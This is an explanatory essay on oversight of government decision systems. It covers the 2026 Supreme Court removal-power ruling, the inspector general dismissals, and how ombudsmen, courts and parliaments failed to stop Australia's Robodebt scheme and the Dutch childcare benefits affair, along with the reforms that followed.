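A regulator with strong powers may hesitate to use them if someone who dislikes the result can dismiss its leaders. Congress used to guard against this by letting the president remove members of many commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional for the FTC, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it.

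According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. In the majority's view, a commission uses executive power when it issues rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. Dozens of other commissions do these things, so the president can now probably remove their members without cause.

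The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, including by hiring software, is likely to be one of the agencies that lose independence from the president. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that when Chief Justice Roberts gave examples of offices that may lack executive power, he named certain courts and the Federal Reserve but not the commission. On the same day, the court upheld the job protections of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Regulators of banks' credit models may therefore keep more independence than regulators of employers' hiring tools.

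The defence of the ruling is that somebody must answer for what regulators do. Roberts wrote that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Suppose a commission's unelected members ignore discriminatory hiring software for five years because they are timid or too close to the industry. Under the old rule, a president could truthfully tell angry voters that the matter was outside his control, but now he can't.

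In an earlier order in the same case, Justice Kagan objected that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports. Bipartisanship allowed a commissioner from the minority party, such as Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump dismissed, to read the files, vote against dropping a case and publish the reasons, and so warn the public from inside the agency. A company under investigation now has to persuade only the president. The dissenters in June added that the majority had left the limits of its rule unclear, including what it means for civil servants.

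The defence works best when a commission oversees private firms, because the president is then a third party who can lose votes by protecting the firms. It is much weaker when the commission examines the president's own departments.

### The dismissal of inspectors general

In January 2025, days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

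A president can defend such dismissals with the same argument that supports the FTC ruling. He is accountable for waste and abuse in the government, so he may want investigators he trusts to find them. Ronald Reagan set a precedent in 1981 when he removed the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later reappointed some of them.

But the argument assumes that voters will know what the president's departments have done, and inspectors general are one of the main ways they find out. Suppose the president has promised savings from the benefits agency's fraud model, and its inspector general is about to report that three in four flags are wrong. If the president dismisses the inspector general first, voters still know that the president is responsible for the agency, but they don't have the information they need to judge its work. Other inspectors general will notice the dismissal and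 may choose safer subjects. Lawfare's scholars ask whether such bodies can understand the government's AI systems well enough and still be independent of the president, now that the court takes this view of his power.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority of votes. On a five-member commission with at most three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require them to win over at least one member from outside the party. But a president who wanted no enforcement could leave the other seats empty, and the commission would then be unable to act.

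Congress could also give more of the oversight to its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, whose head Congress can remove but the president can't. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. The office can therefore examine a federal fraud model and publish its findings, but it can't order the agency to stop using the model.

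## How the checks failed in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia and the Netherlands had nearly every check described so far, including government lawyers, ombudsmen, tribunals, privacy regulators, a free press and parliaments. Both governments still spent years demanding money from people who owed little or nothing. Official inquiries later obtained emails and questioned officials, which revealed who gave most of the warnings and who ignored them.

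### How Robodebt turned irregular earnings into debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law sets their payment fortnight by fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation, and it demanded repayment if the person couldn't prove their real earnings. The demands went back as far as 2010–11, and few people keep payslips that long.

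Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. The department's average is

$$\frac{13{,}000}{26} = 500$$

so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The real income test is more complicated, but suppose it cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 a fortnight. Her false debt is then

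$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 2{,}600$$

or A$2,600, and a 10% recovery fee could raise it to A$2,860. She owes nothing.

Income averaging gave the right result for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight, so the errors fell on people with irregular earnings. In *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

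The department had used tax data before, but its staff had checked the details with employers or claimants. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), they could review about 30,000 cases a year, but one year's data showed mismatches for 260,000 people. The new scheme planned 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. Before the launch, staff had calculated that averaging made debts 13% larger, and someone should have asked whether people really owed the extra money.

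Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement for Robodebt victims in 2021, said the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The advice that Cabinet didn't see

Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. Officials from the two departments discussed the plan in October 2014. Two of the Social Services officials later testified that they had found it laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither said so to Human Services at the time. On 7 November their colleague David Mason wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that nobody could defend such debts in a tribunal. In December a departmental lawyer reached a similar conclusion in a single, more cautious sentence.

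In February 2015 Human Services told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that Social Services believed the plan needed new legislation. But when a Cabinet committee approved the plan in March, as one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, the document it considered mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. An early draft had included a checklist on which someone had marked that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any Human Services lawyer had seen either the draft or the checklist.

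The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services by saying that the plan wouldn't involve averaging. It cleared Morrison, accepting that he had relied on his officials. So the lawyers and policy staff had the right information but no power over another department's project, and the ministers with that power received a document that no longer mentioned the problem.

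Staff who handled the debts objected too. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned the head of the Department of Human Services that the scheme was treating claimants unfairly, but the department continued it. The department also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, then paid the full fee without receiving the final report.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

By the end of 2016, journalists and claimants were publicly questioning the debts, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating. Social Services then asked one of its lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". She said yes, but only "on a general basis", without details of the data involved. At Human Services, an official who had read the outline of the Ombudsman's report told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report".

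In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department's lawyers said the request covered both the 2014 advice and the new advice, but the department sent only the new advice. The Ombudsman's staff noticed a reference to legislative change in the old briefing to Morrison and asked again. The department then sent the 2014 advice and said the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

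In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The acting Ombudsman had left out a draft passage about legality. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's later conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. The deception only partly excuses the Ombudsman's office, which had the 2014 advice by then and could have pressed for an answer. Groves (2025) notes that the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt twice and the Royal Commission heavily criticised both investigations.

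### Tribunal rulings, lawsuits and compensation

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit disputes, got the law right. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the tribunal's first tier made numerous decisions against income averaging. Terry Carney, a tribunal member and law professor, made several of them in 2017. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier rulings. Human Services could accept a loss rather than appeal and risk a public precedent, and go on averaging everyone else's earnings.

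In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which might have ended the matter, but Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. With a judge about to rule on the method, the government consulted its Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaging didn't comply with the law. In November, five years after Mason's email, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone and conceded Amato's case.

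A class action followed, and its 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which a new government set up in 2022, uncovered much of the internal correspondence. Claimants used its evidence to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

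Holding individuals to account took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner took over the case. The report, in March 2026, found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four. Withnell and Wilson will not face prosecution over these findings because the commission did not have enough admissible evidence.

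### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents on low incomes can claim an allowance that covers most of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the claim afterwards. In the early years, this check sometimes came five years later. If officials found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, they reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the parent had already spent it on childcare.

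Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000. The parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay €10,000. If the allowance instead shrank in proportion to the costs actually paid, it would be

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{11{,}800}{12{,}000} \approx 9{,}833$$

and the parent would repay €167, one-sixtieth as much.

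Parliament hadn't clearly asked the tax authority to cancel the childcare allowance rather than reduce it. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' first inquiry, says the state's lawyer told the authority in 2009 that it could reduce the allowance. He called the stricter reading "arguable", and the authority chose that one. But parliament had left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet had argued that the tax authority needed to operate like a machine.

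The authority then refused an affordable payment plan to anyone it suspected of "malice or gross negligence", so the parent in the example would have to repay about €417 a month for two years. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by present-day standards, often because nobody had recorded a proper reason.

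### Nationality and the risk model

After a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud caused a scandal in 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to pick out applications for closer examination. The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of citizenship discriminatory. (SyRI, which a Dutch court struck down the same year, was a separate system.) DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the tax authority also admitted to giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

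Parents could also come under investigation for fraud independently of the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies, and the authority then stopped the allowances of all of an agency's customers at once. Managers assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no evidence for that figure.

A biased model and a harsh rule do different kinds of damage. Suppose 20% of the parents in each of two groups of 10,000 have made the €200 mistake. The model sends 5% of one group and 10% of the other for checking, and officials find every mistake in the files they check.

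| | Parents caught | Repaid under all-or-nothing | Repaid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group checked at 5% | 100 | €1,000,000 | about €16,700 |
| Group checked at 10% | 200 | €2,000,000 | about €33,300 |

The model doubles the second group's losses, while the rule multiplies everyone's by 60. Even if the model had been fair, the rule would still have ruined families, though different ones. The discrimination would still have been wrong under a fair rule, but few people would have lost their homes because of it. The timing also suggests that the rule did more of the harm, because officials were already demanding full repayment from customers of one agency, De Appelbloesem, before the model came into use.

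The two kinds of damage can't be separated this way in Robodebt. The law was sound and the program broke it, so the averaging formula itself created the debts. Automation then let the department apply the formula to hundreds of thousands of people without checking with their employers.

### Who warned the Dutch government

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits department, told its managers that they had wronged the parents in a case called CAF 11 and should compensate them. The managers rejected her advice, and the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, never heard of it. The public saw her memo only in 2020. (She joined the government in 2024 as the state secretary responsible for redress.)

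Parents who went to court usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years without asking whether the repayments were proportionate. Its rulings then became a reason to keep the rule. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the minister then in charge of benefits, wanted parents at De Appelbloesem to pay only their missing contributions, but after a new ruling his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option. The tax authority had originally argued for the strict reading in court, so it and the court could each cite the other as the reason for the rule.

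The National Ombudsman investigated CAF 11 and in August 2017 recommended compensation for 232 families. The Ombudsman couldn't order compensation, and the government treated the case as isolated. When members of parliament asked whether the parents had suffered unnecessarily, Wiebes answered that there was no evidence of it. He later told the inquiry that this answer was idiotic.

Some members of parliament, notably Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking questions, as did journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. In June 2019 the journalists' questions led officials to re-examine CAF 11, and the officials found that the grounds for suspecting the parents had been too weak. On 9 October two ministers decided to make repayments proportionate. The Council of State reversed its position two weeks later, and in November parliament forced the government to suspend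 compulsory recovery.

The data protection authority reported the following year, too late to protect the parents. Its findings still mattered because the parliamentary inquiry had no mandate to examine the use of nationality. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

### What each check lacked

| Check | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
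| Internal lawyers | Power, because other officials decided what to do with their advice | Power, because managers could reject the memo |
| Ombudsman | Some information, and the will to press the question of legality | Power to order compensation |
| Tribunals and courts | The tribunal lacked power beyond the single debt. The Federal Court lacked nothing once someone sued | A reason to act, because judges thought the law required full repayment |
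| Press | Power to stop the scheme | Power, and for years the internal documents |
| Privacy regulator | Mostly power, because its job was privacy rather than benefits law | Information until it investigated |
| Cabinet or parliament | Information, because the proposal left out averaging | Information, because ministers and officials gave incomplete or wrong answers |

Litigation ended Robodebt about nine months after Masterton filed her lawsuit. It succeeded because Masterton and Amato had a reason to sue, their legal aid lawyers understood the method, and the department couldn't treat a judge's ruling as one more lost appeal. In the Netherlands, no single check was enough. Journalists and members of parliament forced the change about two years after the Ombudsman's report and ten years after the state's lawyer had suggested a milder rule.

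### Why it took so long

Technology explains the scale of both affairs better than their cause. Anyone could do Robodebt's calculation on paper, and Human Services staff had occasionally used averages as a last resort before Robodebt. Dutch officials needed no software to cancel a year's allowance over a missing signature.

The law was partly to blame in the Netherlands because it had no hardship clause, which would have given officials and judges an easy way to make exceptions. But the same law could have been read more leniently. In Australia the law supported the claimants' position throughout, so bad law can't explain Robodebt.

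Political pressure better explains why both governments started these schemes and didn't want to stop them. Australian officials had promised about A$1 billion in savings. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by cutting incorrect payments. An official summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), says that welfare fraud was minuscule, contrary to the impression ministers had given. Still, the pressure didn't require an improper order. The officials whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission questioned about it agreed that Morrison had never asked them to avoid legislation. Pressure on officials also doesn't explain why independent ombudsmen and judges failed.

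Many of the checks depended on what the institution told them about itself. Australia's Cabinet read a proposal that Human Services had drafted, and the Ombudsman relied on the departments' descriptions of the scheme and the legal advice. Dutch ministers complained of a "layer of loam" between themselves and the tax authority that blocked bad news, and parliament relied on those ministers. Adding more overseers would have achieved little, because they would have relied on the same accounts. Both governments changed course only after outsiders made officials defend the details of particular cases.

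Political pressure and dependence on official accounts together explain most of the delay, but this explanation doesn't fit everyone. The Australian tribunal members recognized that the department's account was wrong but could help only the person whose case they were hearing. The Dutch judges had enough power to protect the parents, and had their files, but still upheld the repayments. The judges' mistake was mainly one of legal reasoning, and better information might not have corrected it.

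### Reforms up to 2026

The Dutch government abolished the all-or-nothing rule in December 2019 and added a hardship clause the next year. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) says the inquiry also blamed digitisation and budget cuts, which had reduced help for people who struggled with forms.

Compensation in the Dutch case has been both slow and poorly targeted. Many parents were still waiting for effective help in 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The finance ministry also paid at least 20,000 people who weren't really victims, according to a newspaper investigation summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, those payments would total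 €600 million. The government seems to have compensated people without looking properly at their individual cases, as it had when it punished parents.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments attach legal advice to the proposals they send to Cabinet, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Both changes addressed points where the warnings had stopped. The prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that both were in place. The requirement to attach legal advice is probably the more useful, since with it ministers would have received the 2014 advice whether or not Withnell told the truth.

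The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. Three years later, in July 2026, the government moved to regulate such decisions, with the attorney-general in charge (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) includes the planned framework among the government's wider considerations on AI safety.

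An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises it as requiring agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would also generally stop agencies from automating decisions that need discretion. The explanations might have helped Robodebt's victims learn about the averaging sooner. The risk assessments might not have helped if Human Services had completed them the way it completed the checklist in 2014.

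In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of a faulty computer system and failures to apply the law correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department promised "necessary IT changes" and better training, while advocates objected that the government hadn't shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The Royal Commission had suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. That body could have tested the repairs before the penalties resumed.
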